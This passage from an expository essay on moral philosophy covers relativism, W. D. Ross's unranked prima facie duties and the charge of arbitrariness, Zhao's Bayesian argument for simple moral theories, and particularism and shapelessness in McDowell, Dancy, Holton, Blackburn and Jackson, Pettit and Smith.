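On Scanlon's view, a custom affects people's duties only when the shared principles give it weight. Tipping may matter because waiters depend on tips, but a code that permits slavery does not make slavery permissible if nobody could justify it to the slaves. Under the society's-code principle, whatever the code permits is permissible. This is a large moral difference, but it does not make the society's-code principle relativist, because both principles apply to everyone. Boghossian counts the codes that people endorse among their circumstances, and argues that a morality relative to circumstances in this broad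 sense still contains universal moral facts.

Harman, though a relativist, has a similar doubt about the society's-code principle. He finds it implausible and not clearly relativist, since it might be a moral principle that applies universally. His own definition of relativism requires two people with different duties and no shared moral demand that accounts for the difference. "Conform to the code of your own society" is such a demand. Kagan likewise says that in an interesting relativism, basic principles must vary, not just the duties that people derive from them. If the society's-code principle is itself basic, all the rules in the codes are derived.

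Some philosophers hold that the correct moral rules are those that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Kagan also considers a version relative to each society, in which members must follow the rules that would have the best results if that society followed them, whatever the members believe. He calls this a form of relativism, at least if different societies end up with different basic rules. By Harman's test it is universalism, because a single principle applies to everyone, though it can select different rules for different societies.

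Real relativism cannot include the shared demand. Velleman illustrates this in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* with two African peoples who need shelter. A relativist has to say that exactly the same facts are a complete reason for the Mbuti to build a lean-to and for the Kikuyu to build a hut. Saying that being a homeless Mbuti is a reason to build a lean-to and being a homeless Kikuyu is a reason to build a hut is not enough, because members of both communities could accept both statements. Membership of a community must affect what counts as a reason without being one of the facts that make up the reason.

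Boghossian thinks that relativists cannot do this without losing morality. If the only moral facts are of the form "according to code M, this is wrong", then people with opposite views can agree on all of them. Someone who campaigns for girls' education can accept that educating girls is wrong according to the Taliban's code. Such statements describe codes, and nobody has to act on them.

Velleman answers that the same fact can guide action when expressed one way but not another. "Washington Square is straight ahead" helps a lost pedestrian. "Washington Square is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on New Year's Day" helps only if the pedestrian knows that he is Velleman and that it is noon on New Year's Day. Similarly, "this is wrong", said within a community and meaning "wrong for us", can guide its members, while an anthropologist's report of the same fact cannot. This explains how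 a local rule could guide people, but not why they should care about it. To explain why they should care, Velleman relies on what he calls speculative sociology, in which people need to live with others and so need to be understandable to them.

It is unclear whether the reply succeeds. In *The Problem for Normative Cultural Relativism*, Tilley examined twenty-four candidate formulations and found none that was clear, plausible and faithful to what leading cultural relativists want, which includes a serious alternative to universalism. But a formulation of any length can fail that test, and relativism without a shared moral demand can be stated briefly. Harman bases his version on the claims that a moral demand applies to people only if it is rational for them to accept it, and that it can be rational for different people to accept different demands "all the way down". He thinks, for example,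 that some professional criminals reject the demand not to kill without being ignorant, confused or irrational. Many philosophers would dispute both claims, but the claims fit into one sentence, so the brevity of a moral theory does not rule out relativism.

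## Ross's list of duties: whether unranked principles are arbitrary

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that morality has several basic principles and no formula for choosing between them, yet does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. His view is almost the reverse of the society's-code principle, which is brief and makes people's duties vary from place to place. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued mainly against G. E. Moore, who believed that an act is right when it produces more good than anything else the person could have done. Ross called this view "ideal utilitarianism" because Moore counted other things besides pleasure as good. Ross objected that it treats other people only as possible beneficiaries. A neighbour may also be a man's creditor, his friend, or someone he has made a promise to, and Ross thought that each of these relations creates its own duty.

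### Five duties and no ranking

Ross calls his basic principles prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it had no other morally important features. Ross apologises for the Latin phrase, which means "at first sight", because it suggests that the duty might turn out to be an illusion, whereas he means "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation".

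His first list has seven entries. He then argues that justice (by which he means happiness in proportion to merit) and self-improvement are both ways of producing good, so they belong under beneficence. That leaves five:

- fidelity, the duty to keep promises, including implicit ones;
- reparation, the duty to make up for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, the duty to return services;
- beneficence, the duty to produce as much good as possible;
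- non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) works through a conflict between two of Ross's duties. Suppose a woman has agreed to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way she comes across an accident with several victims. She knows first aid and could keep them alive until the paramedics arrive. Going to the café is prima facie right because it keeps a promise, and prima facie wrong because it gives up a great deal of good. The reverse is true of helping the victims. Ross would set out every such feature of each act, then judge which act has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Here he would tell her to help the victims. But the promise still counts, so she will feel some compunction about breaking it and ought to make it up to her friend somehow.

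In other conflicts, Ross thinks the promise should win. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with no other difference between the acts. Ross thinks one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger gain would justify breaking it. No strict ranking of the two duties gives the right answer in both kinds of case, on his view. If fidelity always came first, the woman would have to leave the victims and go for coffee, and if beneficence always came first, people would have to break their promises for the smallest gain.

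Ross thinks some duties tend to be weightier than others. Not injuring people is generally more binding than helping them, and promises normally come before benevolence. But he says that for comparing duties in a particular case, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down". He quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

Ross's list is therefore concise, because anyone could learn the five duties in a minute. Morality as he describes it is not codifiable, at least as far as he can see, because the list does not yield a verdict when two duties conflict. Yet Ross was not a relativist. He held that the principles of prima facie duty are as much a part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the axioms of geometry, and would hold in any possible universe that contained moral agents. He may have been wrong about that, but his position contains no obvious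 contradiction, so anyone who infers relativism from the lack of a formula needs a further premise.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Critics have long suspected that a list like this is arbitrary. Before Ross, Mill had written in the opening chapter of *Utilitarianism* that there ought to be one fundamental principle at the root of morality or, if there are several, "a determinate order of precedence among them". He added that the rule for deciding between them should be self-evident.

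John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), calls this difficulty "the priority problem". He uses "intuitionism" for any view with several basic principles and no rule for weighing them. The encyclopedia's article on Ross quotes Rawls as saying that without reasonable criteria for weighing principles, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". Rawls concluded that an intuitionist conception of justice is only half a conception.

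The Oxford philosopher H. W. B. Joseph made a related complaint about the list itself in 1931, objecting that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". If the duties on the list are unconnected, nothing seems to explain why it includes gratitude but not, say, loyalty to one's country. Ross calls his principles self-evident and admits that he cannot prove them to anyone who disagrees, so he can only ask them to think again.

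Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, discusses Kagan's version of the charge. In the example, a slaveholder finds that a principle based on skin colour fits all his intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped. The fit does nothing to justify the principle. Kagan concludes that we should reject any "dangling" distinction, meaning one that seems to matter morally although no more general distinction explains why. Ross's method is to reflect on what thoughtful people really think, and the slaveholder could claim to have done the same.

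Together, these objections make a fairly strong case. Suppose a father has promised to attend his daughter's concert, and a stranger with a broken wrist needs a lift to hospital. Two people accept all five duties and agree about the facts, but one thinks the father should go to the concert and the other thinks he should drive the stranger. Neither can cite a rule that the other has overlooked. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) quotes Henry Richardson, who accepts that people can balance principles intuitively but complains of the method's "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". A relativist would add that each person is applying a different standard, and that neither standard is correct.

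### Is the list a heap?

In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton (1996) gives the fullest reply to the complaint about the list. He argues that Ross, like utilitarians, explains many everyday duties by a few basic ones. For example, the duty not to lie is not on the list. Ross thinks lying is usually wrong because it injures the person lied to, and because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they think. This explanation also accounts for exceptions. McNaughton points out that in the card game Cheat, where players have to lie, a father who lies to his children breaks no implicit promise and arguably does them no harm, so his lies are not wrong.

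The duty to obey the law is another compound duty. It rests partly on gratitude for what the state has provided, partly on an implicit promise residents make by staying, and partly on the good that the laws do. Under a very bad government the laws no longer do good, so the duty is weaker.

The structure also lets critics argue for changes to the list. They can show that one item is a case of another, as Ross did with justice, or that some duty does not derive from any of the five and should be added. Loyalty to one's country, for instance, might come under gratitude, and if it does not, there is a case for adding it. Such arguments may not persuade everyone, but they rest on more than conflicting intuitions.

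McNaughton adds that nobody calls Euclid's geometry a heap because it has five axioms rather than one. This is a good answer to the complaint that the duties are unconnected, but it does not help with the priority problem. Euclid's axioms together entail the theorems, whereas Ross's duties do not entail that the woman should stop at the accident. Ross himself points out that no triangle has two features that tend to give it opposite properties, while moral acts always have some features that tend to make them right and others that tend to make them wrong.

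Kagan's slaveholder example is harder to answer, because it shows that a principle can match someone's intuitions and still be worthless. Ross allows people to reject a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, and a slaveholder's convictions about skin colour presumably conflict with many of his beliefs about suffering. But Kagan's remedy of rejecting every dangling distinction goes too far. Zhao notes that most people think someone who deliberately drowns another person is worse than someone who lets a person drown, and would still think so even if no deeper distinction explained the difference. Kagan himself admits that explanations have to stop somewhere. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, treats the difference between producing the most good and producing less as basic, so consequentialism has a dangling distinction too. Having one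 dangling distinction instead of five may be an advantage, but not because dangling distinctions are always arbitrary.

### What a ranking would add

An order of precedence, which Mill required, would be easy to add to Ross's list. Five duties can be ranked in 120 ways, so specifying one ranking takes only seven bits. Someone could choose a ranking by lot and add the instruction to satisfy the first duty completely before considering the second, and so on. Many conflicts would then have a definite answer, but the answers would be more arbitrary than Ross's judgments because they would depend on chance. Mill saw this, which is presumably why he wanted the order to be self-evident as well as definite.

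Philosophers who rank their principles disagree about the order. Furlan gives examples from medical ethics, where Tristram Engelhardt puts autonomy before beneficence, while Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser put non-maleficence above their other principles. Rawls gives basic rights priority over the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. The encyclopedia's article suggests that a follower of Ross could ask whether a massive benefit to the worst off might justify a trivial violation of someone's rights. If it might, Rawls's ranking makes his theory systematic but gives a false verdict in that case.

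Ross once made this kind of mistake himself, by ranking goods more strictly than duties. He held that any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, which makes his theory of value more definite than his theory of duty but less believable. Skelton (2024), in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, finds the ranking implausible because it seems worth losing a little virtue to prevent a great deal of pain.

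McNaughton considers a partial ranking, in which especially serious cases of one duty might outweigh every case of another, even though milder cases do not. He doubts this is true of promises, since most people think even a solemn promise may be broken in some situations. But he thinks there is a case for it with non-maleficence. It can be right to cause a slight harm to prevent a disaster, but perhaps never right to kill an innocent child for the sake of a good result. Such a rule would settle some conflicts between duties, but not all.

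In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams questions the demand for a higher principle to settle conflicts between duties. If there is a truth about ethics, he asks, "why is there any expectation that it should be simple?" He suggests that we may need as many ethical concepts to describe it as we find we need. He also rejects the assumption that we can rationally weigh two considerations only by comparing how much of some third thing each contains. People compare jobs, holidays and companions without measuring them all on a single scale, and often reach conclusions they regard as reasonable.

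This undermines the idea that unranked principles must be irrational, but it gives Ross only limited support. Williams puts the point about truth conditionally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes him as cautious about absolute truth in ethics. He explains the variety of our ethical ideas as the inheritance of a long tradition with many religious and social strands, an explanation a relativist could fully accept.

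### No formula, or no answer?

The priority problem combines the claim that no formula settles conflicts between duties with the claim that nothing settles them. Ross accepts the first and rejects the second. He imagines thinking, with partial knowledge, that act A is his duty, and then seeing, with perfect knowledge, that his duty was act B. He would then say that B had been the right act all along, although nobody should blame him for doing A. On this view, his judgment about which duty prevails can be mistaken because there is a correct answer.

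Ross compares the judgment with deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by logic from a list of the poem's merits and defects. The comparison may not persuade a relativist, who is likely to think that beauty is a matter of taste too. Chaitin's number Omega is a safer example of the logical point, because each of its digits has a definite value even though no short formula produces them.

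A judgment made without a formula can still have reasons behind it. The woman at the accident can give as reasons that several people might die, that the meeting was only for coffee, and that her friend will understand. Some of these reasons would disappear if the facts were different. She has no rule for turning them into a verdict, but her choice is not arbitrary in the way that a ransom of one mina is, because on Ross's view her choosing to stop is not what makes it right to stop.

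Sometimes there may be no answer to which duty is weightier. Zhao mentions Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance and staying home to look after his mother, and suggests that the two duties might have been equally strong. If so, the student could not have found out which was weightier, however much he knew. But this would be true whoever judged the case, so it would not follow that he ought to join the resistance by one society's standard and stay home by another's, with neither standard correct.

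The real weakness of Ross's position is that it offers little help in finding the answer. He calls our sense of duty in particular cases "highly fallible" but says it is the only guide we have. When two careful people disagree about the father and the concert, Ross can say that at least one of them is mistaken (unless the duties are exactly balanced), but he cannot say how to find out which. That is a reason for doubt, but it is the familiar argument for relativism from disagreements that reasoning cannot settle, and it does not depend on the number of principles. As Ross points out, an ideal utilitarian who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure can rely only on an opinion about which is the greater good. A single principle therefore still requires an unexplained comparison, though between goods instead of duties.

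### Zhao's argument for simplicity

Williams asks why anyone should expect ethical truth to be simple. Zhao has an answer of sorts, which applies to "radical moral theorizing", Zhao's term for the search for a consistent, simple and deep moral theory even if that means rejecting many ordinary judgments.

The argument begins with science. If two students hand in exactly the same essay, it is far more likely that they wrote it together than that each wrote the same words alone. The explanation with one cause is simpler, but simplicity is only part of the reason to prefer it. The matching essays are very probable if the students worked together, and almost impossible if they did not. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds for the two explanations by the ratio of those probabilities. Collaboration is then much more likely, unless it was extremely implausible to begin with.

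Zhao then applies this to morality. Suppose that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. One hypothesis, like Ross's, is that there are many separate duties. Another is that all these acts are wrong because of a single feature, such as causing suffering. If there are *n* possible duties, each of which might or might not be real, the first hypothesis allows 2^*n* different sets of moral facts. If there are *m* features that might be the one that matters, the second allows only *m*. The actual facts are one of the possibilities in each case, so they are much more probable on the second hypothesis. (The number 2^*n* also appeared in the counting argument about tables of verdicts, for the same reason.)

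Zhao gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the argument. If *n* and *m* are both 10 and all the possibilities under each hypothesis are equally likely, the actual facts have a probability of 1/1,024 given many duties and 1/10 given a single principle. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand and the single principle fits all ten facts, the single-principle hypothesis is now about 100 times as probable as the other.

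In practice, we have fallible judgments instead of known facts. Suppose that each judgment has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the best single principle conflicts with *k* of the ten. Ignoring the other nine features, the probability of the judgments is

- on the single-principle hypothesis: 1/10 × 0.9^(10−*k*) × 0.1^*k*;
- on the hypothesis of many duties: 1/1,024, whatever the judgments are.

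The odds change quickly as the number of conflicts grows:

| Judgments that conflict with the single principle | Which hypothesis is ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | Single principle, by about 36 to 1 |
| 1 | Single principle, by about 4 to 1 |
| 2 | Many duties, by about 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | Many duties, by about 20 to 1 |

In this example, the single principle remains more likely than the list after one conflicting judgment, but not after two. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone who initially thought the single principle ten times as likely as the list would still favor it by more than 4 to 1 after two conflicts. The result also depends on how finely we divide the duties, and it is hard to say whether promises to friends and promises to strangers should count as one duty or two. Four conflicts among twenty possible duties is the same proportion as two among ten, but it leaves the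 single principle ahead by about 1.9 to 1.

Ross could also object to giving each duty even odds, since he thinks it self-evident that injuring people is prima facie wrong. If a believer in many duties had given each of the ten actual facts a 90 per cent chance in advance, the probability of all ten together would have been about 35 per cent, higher than the single principle's 10 per cent. Zhao could reply that this confidence comes from the same judgments that are supposed to be the evidence. The reply seems fair, but then the argument will not persuade anyone who regards those judgments as knowledge.

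Zhao says that people who believe in moral truths will disagree about how far to pursue simplicity because they answer two questions differently. The first is how likely our ordinary moral judgments are to be false. Ross trusted these judgments and produced a theory close to common sense, whereas Michael Huemer, who suspects that many of them are biased, is much more willing to revise them. The second is how simple we should expect moral truth to be before we look at any judgments. Naturalists, who think that moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simplicity because nature often has simple explanations. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are separate from the natural world, so they don't have this reason to expect simplicity. Ross was a non-naturalist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*.

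### Why the argument needs moral truths

The argument assumes that there are moral facts for a theory to match. Zhao concludes that people who deny this have no such reason to want a simple theory at the expense of their ordinary judgments, and finds the obvious substitutes weak. Convenience is a weak reason because people already make most everyday moral judgments without effort, while working out what utilitarianism requires can be extremely hard. Another possible reason is a liking for unified principles. Bennett, who does not believe in moral facts, explains his own search for general principles by a wish to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao replies that such a taste is a poor basis for condemning people who do not share it.

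Zhao concludes that there may be no justification for radical moral theorizing without moral truths, but has examined only some of the possible justifications. Expressivists might also find a way to make sense of probabilities for moral claims, although Zhao doubts it.

Zhao's argument separates those who believe in moral truths from those who do not. It does not address whether those truths are the same for everyone, so it does not favour objective morality over relativism. Zhao uses "realism" unusually broadly, for the view that there are moral truths in a robust sense of "truth", including truths that depend on people's minds. A relativist who believes that stealing really is wrong relative to a society's code is a realist on this definition, and can use the same argument to look for a simple principle behind the society's judgments.

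### Is the lack of a simple theory evidence against realism?

Zhao's reasoning does not imply that there are no moral truths just because philosophers have looked for a simple theory for centuries without agreeing on one. Moral truths can give us a reason to look for a simple theory without guaranteeing that there is one. Similarly, a detective has good reason to check whether the same thief committed two burglaries, but both burglaries still happened if the thieves were different.

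The failure to find an agreed simple theory could still be some evidence against moral truths, if it is less likely when there are moral truths than when there are none. It seems to count most against naturalism, because naturalists expected simplicity. As a rough illustration, suppose we start with equal confidence in naturalist realism, non-naturalist realism and the view that there are no moral truths, and that the chance of finding such a theory by now was 50 per cent if naturalism is true and 10 per cent on each of the other two views. After the failure, our confidence in naturalism should fall from 33 to about 22 per cent, and our confidence in each of the others should rise to about 39 per cent. Confidence in realism as a whole falls only from 67 to 61 per cent, because half of the confidence we lose in naturalism shifts to non-naturalism.

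These numbers are invented, and someone who thought that non-naturalists should also have expected simplicity would get a larger drop. Simple theories such as utilitarianism exist, but nobody has found one that fits the judgments most people make. A realist can explain this by saying that moral truth is complicated, as Ross would, or that many of the judgments are mistaken, as Huemer would. Evolutionary explanations of moral belief may also give reasons to doubt the judgments, but those reasons would not depend on the length of the theory.

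The evidence for relativism in particular is weaker still, because relativists also believe in moral truths in Zhao's sense. The lack of a simple theory would favour relativism over Ross's view only if it were more likely when moral truths depend on societies than when they do not. This is somewhat plausible, since codes with the kind of long and mixed history Williams describes could be expected to be untidy. But then the history of the codes supports relativism, and it would do so equally well if it had left a society with a single commandment.

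## McDowell and Dancy: moral judgment that no rule captures

Ross had no formula for weighing his duties against each other, but he thought each duty always counts in the same direction. If an act keeps a promise, that counts in its favour, even when something else matters more. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects even this regularity. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral truth or moral thought does not depend on general principles. If he is right, a list like Ross's is misleading as well as incomplete, and morality is even further from having a concise description.

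### A joke that counts for, against or not at all

Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that the same consideration may be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and no reason at all in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a funny remark. Over dinner with friends, a remark's being funny is a reason to make it. During a two-minute silence it is a reason not to, because the funnier the remark is, the more people will laugh. If the remark would humiliate a guest, its being funny may not count in its favour at all.

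Dancy calls the offensiveness of a remark a defeater, because it cancels the reason that the humour would otherwise have given. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler: it lets the humour be a reason but is not itself a reason. An unduly sombre mood is an intensifier, because it makes the humour a stronger reason.

A follower of Ross could object that this leaves out part of the reason. The full reason may be that the remark was funny, harmless and welcome, and this longer reason may count in favour everywhere. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues for something similar on the grounds that nothing about value is arbitrary. If humour counts in one case and not in another, something must explain the difference, and Raz thinks that whatever explains it belongs to the reason. Dancy can agree that there is always an explanation but deny that all of it belongs to the reason. For example,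 someone who tells a joke at dinner does it because the joke is funny, not because nobody has called for silence.

Even if Dancy wins this dispute, holism alone does not exclude principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, have pointed out that the effects of context may themselves follow rules. Humour might work like this:

- if the remark is offensive or the audience will not appreciate it, its humour counts for nothing;
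- otherwise, if the occasion calls for silence, its humour counts against making it;
- otherwise, its humour counts in favour of making it.

Humour is then as changeable as Dancy believes, but three lines cover every case. Richard Holton gives a more everyday example in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). The worms in a compost heap die if it gets too acid or too alkaline, so adding alkaline material is good for an acid heap and bad for an alkaline one, but this doesn't mean that composting has no principles.

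Dancy replies that if reasons depend so heavily on context, any true moral principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same as being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in some contexts and not in others, but the principle behind this would not be an accident.

Particularists therefore need more than holism. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes them as also claiming that no finite statement covers when a feature gives a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Ross came close to the claim about combining reasons. The claim about when a feature gives a reason goes beyond Ross, and examples like the joke cannot establish it, because each is compatible with a slightly longer rule.

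### Holton: a principle for every truth, but no complete set

Holton's own argument for particularism is that a moral rule would have to keep getting longer. Suppose someone proposes that one should not kill. A critic mentions self-defence, so the proposer adds an exception. The critic then asks about a man who provoked the attack to have an excuse for killing, and the exception needs an exception. If this never ends, no finite set of principles gives the right verdict in every possible case.

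The word "finite" matters because particularists generally accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, so two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. An infinite list of every possible situation with its verdict would therefore capture all of morality. A table of 1,024 verdicts is a finite set of principles, even if someone filled it in by flipping coins. Holton's particularism requires a world with no limit to the features that might matter.

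However, it does not require any verdict to be without a principle. Holton distinguishes two claims:

- There is a finite set of true principles that yields every true moral verdict.
- For every true moral verdict, there is a finite set of true principles that yields it.

He rejects the first and accepts the second, a combination he calls principled particularism. Similarly, every door in a hotel may have a key even if there is no master key.

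There is a technical obstacle. Adding a premise to a valid argument can never make it invalid, yet the news that a killing was in self-defence seems to overturn the argument that it was wrong. Holton gets round this with a clause that he calls "That's it":

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

"That's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts of the case, overrides the ones in the argument. If the killing was in self-defence, the third line is false, so the argument is still valid but does not prove its conclusion.

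The clause is less of a trick than it may look, because other kinds of reasoning depend on similar ones. A guest who wants to talk to the most influential person at a party needs to know who is there, and also that nobody else is. A utilitarian who adds up the pleasures and pains an act will cause has to assume the list is complete. The clause is also a real claim, since people who disagree about a moral argument often disagree about whether it has left something out. Holton admits that nobody could be certain of the clause if there are infinitely many principles. His principles are therefore much more useful for justifying a verdict than for finding one, because nobody knows in advance which principles to start with.

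Part of Holton's proposal is unfinished. Take the false principle that if something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it. It is false only if there is a case in which "that's it" holds and you shouldn't kill. But anyone can add an idle condition such as "and grass is green" to the true principle against killing, and the longer principle then overrides the false one in every such case. "That's it" would never hold, and the false principle would be trivially true. To avoid this, Holton says that principles with idle conditions are not moral principles, but he concedes that it is not obvious how to work this out in detail.

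Some philosophers object that a morality without a complete set of principles would be arbitrary or impossible to learn. Holton replies by comparing ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of axioms proves all the truths of arithmetic without also proving falsehoods, but people don't think this makes arithmetic arbitrary, and children still learn it. The comparison shows that a body of truths can lack a complete set of principles without being true for some people and false for others. It doesn't show that ethics lacks such a set, because Gödel had a proof, whereas Holton relies on the expectation that critics will always find another exception.

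### McDowell's argument for moral truth

In his 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, John McDowell suggested that the things a moral word applies to may share nothing that can be stated in non-moral terms, an idea that became known as shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes an example from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, make fun of someone who is easily hurt, or leave a person off a party guest list, but a doctor who performs a painful spinal tap is not being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share without using the word "cruel" or something close to it.

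One might expect this to be an argument against moral truth, but McDowell uses it to defend the view that moral judgments state truths. His target is non-cognitivism, the family of views, including expressivism, on which moral judgments voice attitudes instead of describing anything. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

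1. Some moral words serve to make genuine judgments, and are not just "a kind of sounding off".
2. If non-cognitivism is true, a word can serve to make genuine judgments only if it picks out a kind of thing that exists whatever anyone values.
3. If a word picks out a kind like that, an outsider could learn what it applies to without trying to understand what its users care about.
4. For at least one moral word that serves to make genuine judgments, no outsider could do this.
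5. So non-cognitivism is false.

The second premise comes from a particular picture of non-cognitivism, in which someone who calls an act cruel first detects some natural feature of it and then reacts with dislike. The natural feature keeps the use of the word consistent. Without such a feature, uses of the word seem to be a series of unconnected outbursts.

We can see the appeal of the fourth premise by imagining an anthropologist who records every act that the people of a village call cruel, but never asks what bothers them about these acts. McDowell doubts that she could predict which acts they will call cruel next. She would at least have to see the point of their disapproval, even if she didn't share it.

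Philosophers call cruelty a thick concept because it seems to describe and evaluate at once. But as Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, McDowell's remarks are about evaluation in general, so they also apply to "right" and "wrong".

Philosophers usually call McDowell a moral realist, though in a wider sense than the one used here. He holds that people with the right upbringing can perceive that an act is cruel, and that the perception can be correct, but that cruelty is not wholly independent of human responses.

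### Blackburn's reply

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, rejects the second premise. If a word expresses an attitude, its users may have that attitude towards things that have nothing else in common. Blackburn's examples of shapeless words include "funny" and "gross". A pun, a pratfall and a politician's slip of the tongue can all make people laugh, and we have no reason to expect them to share another feature that explains why. Human reactions depend on a complicated psychology, so a non-cognitivist should not be surprised if the things people condemn form no natural class.

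Blackburn still wants moral judgments to be more than outbursts, but his idea of consistency is less demanding. People who react differently to two cases should worry if they can't find any difference between them. It doesn't follow that all the cases to which they react in the same way must share a feature.

Hare, another non-cognitivist, rejected the fourth premise instead. He thought that a man who cared nothing for kindness could still predict whom other people would call kind, by noticing that someone new resembled the people they already called kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what McDowell questions, that the man could notice this resemblance without grasping why people value kindness. Blackburn seems to think that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a describable pattern, partly because such words are easier to teach. So he claims only that non-cognitivism would be unharmed if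 moral words in general were shapeless, not that they are.

McDowell and Blackburn can therefore agree that the things a moral word applies to share no non-moral pattern, and still disagree about whether moral judgments state truths. Even a proof that "wrong" is shapeless in this sense would be compatible with both positions, so it would not settle which of them is right.

Even if only people who understand a community's concerns can see what is cruel, as in McDowell's example of the anthropologist, it doesn't follow that acts are cruel only relative to the community. Being able to recognise cruelty is different from making an act cruel. A visitor who is new to English may be unable to tell when a remark is sarcastic, but that doesn't make the remark sincere for the visitor. A relativist would have to add that another community could judge the same act by a different standard and be no less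 correct, and nothing in McDowell's argument supports that.

### Pain, horses and other words without a pattern

Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to moral words. He separates two versions of the thesis. The weaker version is that the meaning of "cruel" contains no non-moral definition. Non-cognitivists can easily accept this, because they think deciding what is cruel takes moral judgment and not just a command of English. The stronger version is that even the acts on a complete and correct list of cruel acts would have no unifying similarity that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature, and thinks that for all we know it may be true or false.

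The view that no rule captures moral judgment is attractive because someone who doesn't understand "cruel" seems unable to get from familiar examples to new ones. But this is true of many other words. It is hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or a synonym. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define "horse" and "red". Biologists may be unable to define some body parts by the molecules that produce them, because these parts can develop normally even after the loss of a gene when other genes serve the same function.

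Some of these examples are better than others. Horses share an ancestry and most of their DNA, so "horse" is better evidence that people can use a word without a definition than evidence that there is no pattern to find.

Mental states make a better comparison. Many philosophers think that creatures with very different bodies can feel pain. A human's pain and an octopus's pain might have nothing physical in common but play a similar role, such as resulting from injury and making the animal withdraw. No physical pattern would then unite all pains. Väyrynen notes that every individual pain could still be a physical event. Nor would the lack of a pattern show that whether a patient is in pain depends on the doctor's society. It is hard to see why it should show more in ethics than it does here.

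McDowell could accept the comparison and extend it, since he thinks that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in learning the rule. Väyrynen replies that this would be a controversial view about thought and language in general, and that shapelessness does not specifically support it. A relativist who relied on this view would also have to treat arithmetic the same way as morality, which few moral relativists want to do.

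Some moral words may seem shapeless only because their standards shift with context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee have very different ages, so no single minimum age applies to everything people call old. But in a conversation about redwoods, "old" covers all those above a certain age. Similarly, Väyrynen suggests that in a given context "selfish" may apply to anyone who prefers their own happiness to a sufficiently greater gain for others. The context fixes how much greater the gain has to be, and anyone can understand that threshold without having the idea of selfishness.

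### Jackson, Pettit and Smith on finite learners

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there must be a pattern. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000, reprinted 2024) begins with the way non-moral information changes our verdicts. We hear that a woman broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

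Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, but can then apply it to cases they have never met. Being finite, they cannot have learned the answer for every case separately. The three philosophers argue that the best explanation is that people have grasped something the examples have in common.

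The pattern behind "right" need not be one simple feature. Wittgenstein argued that games have no common feature and are united only by overlapping similarities. Suppose the first and second of four games share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern, and allow that the one behind "right" may be enormously complex.

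Suppose a child receives one moral lesson every minute for sixteen hours a day, from birth to the age of twenty, or about seven million lessons in all. In the world with forty features, those lessons would cover fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible situations. If coin flips had settled the verdicts, the lessons would not help with new cases, and the child would get about half of them right. Real people do much better than that, at least as measured by agreement with other people who know how to use the word. Nearly everyone would say that it is wrong to drop a piano on a stranger for fun, though few have ever discussed it. Some of this ability may be inborn rather than learned, but inborn tendencies are also finite.

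Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts had nothing non-moral in common, it would be incredible that people apply the same word to just those acts so consistently. This is why we expect people who accept abortion but oppose infanticide to explain the difference, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural to explain why they don't oppose glasses. However, these demands require only a relevant difference between two cases, not a feature that all right acts share, and Blackburn's weaker idea of consistency already includes that requirement.

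### Garfield's objection and Tsu's defence

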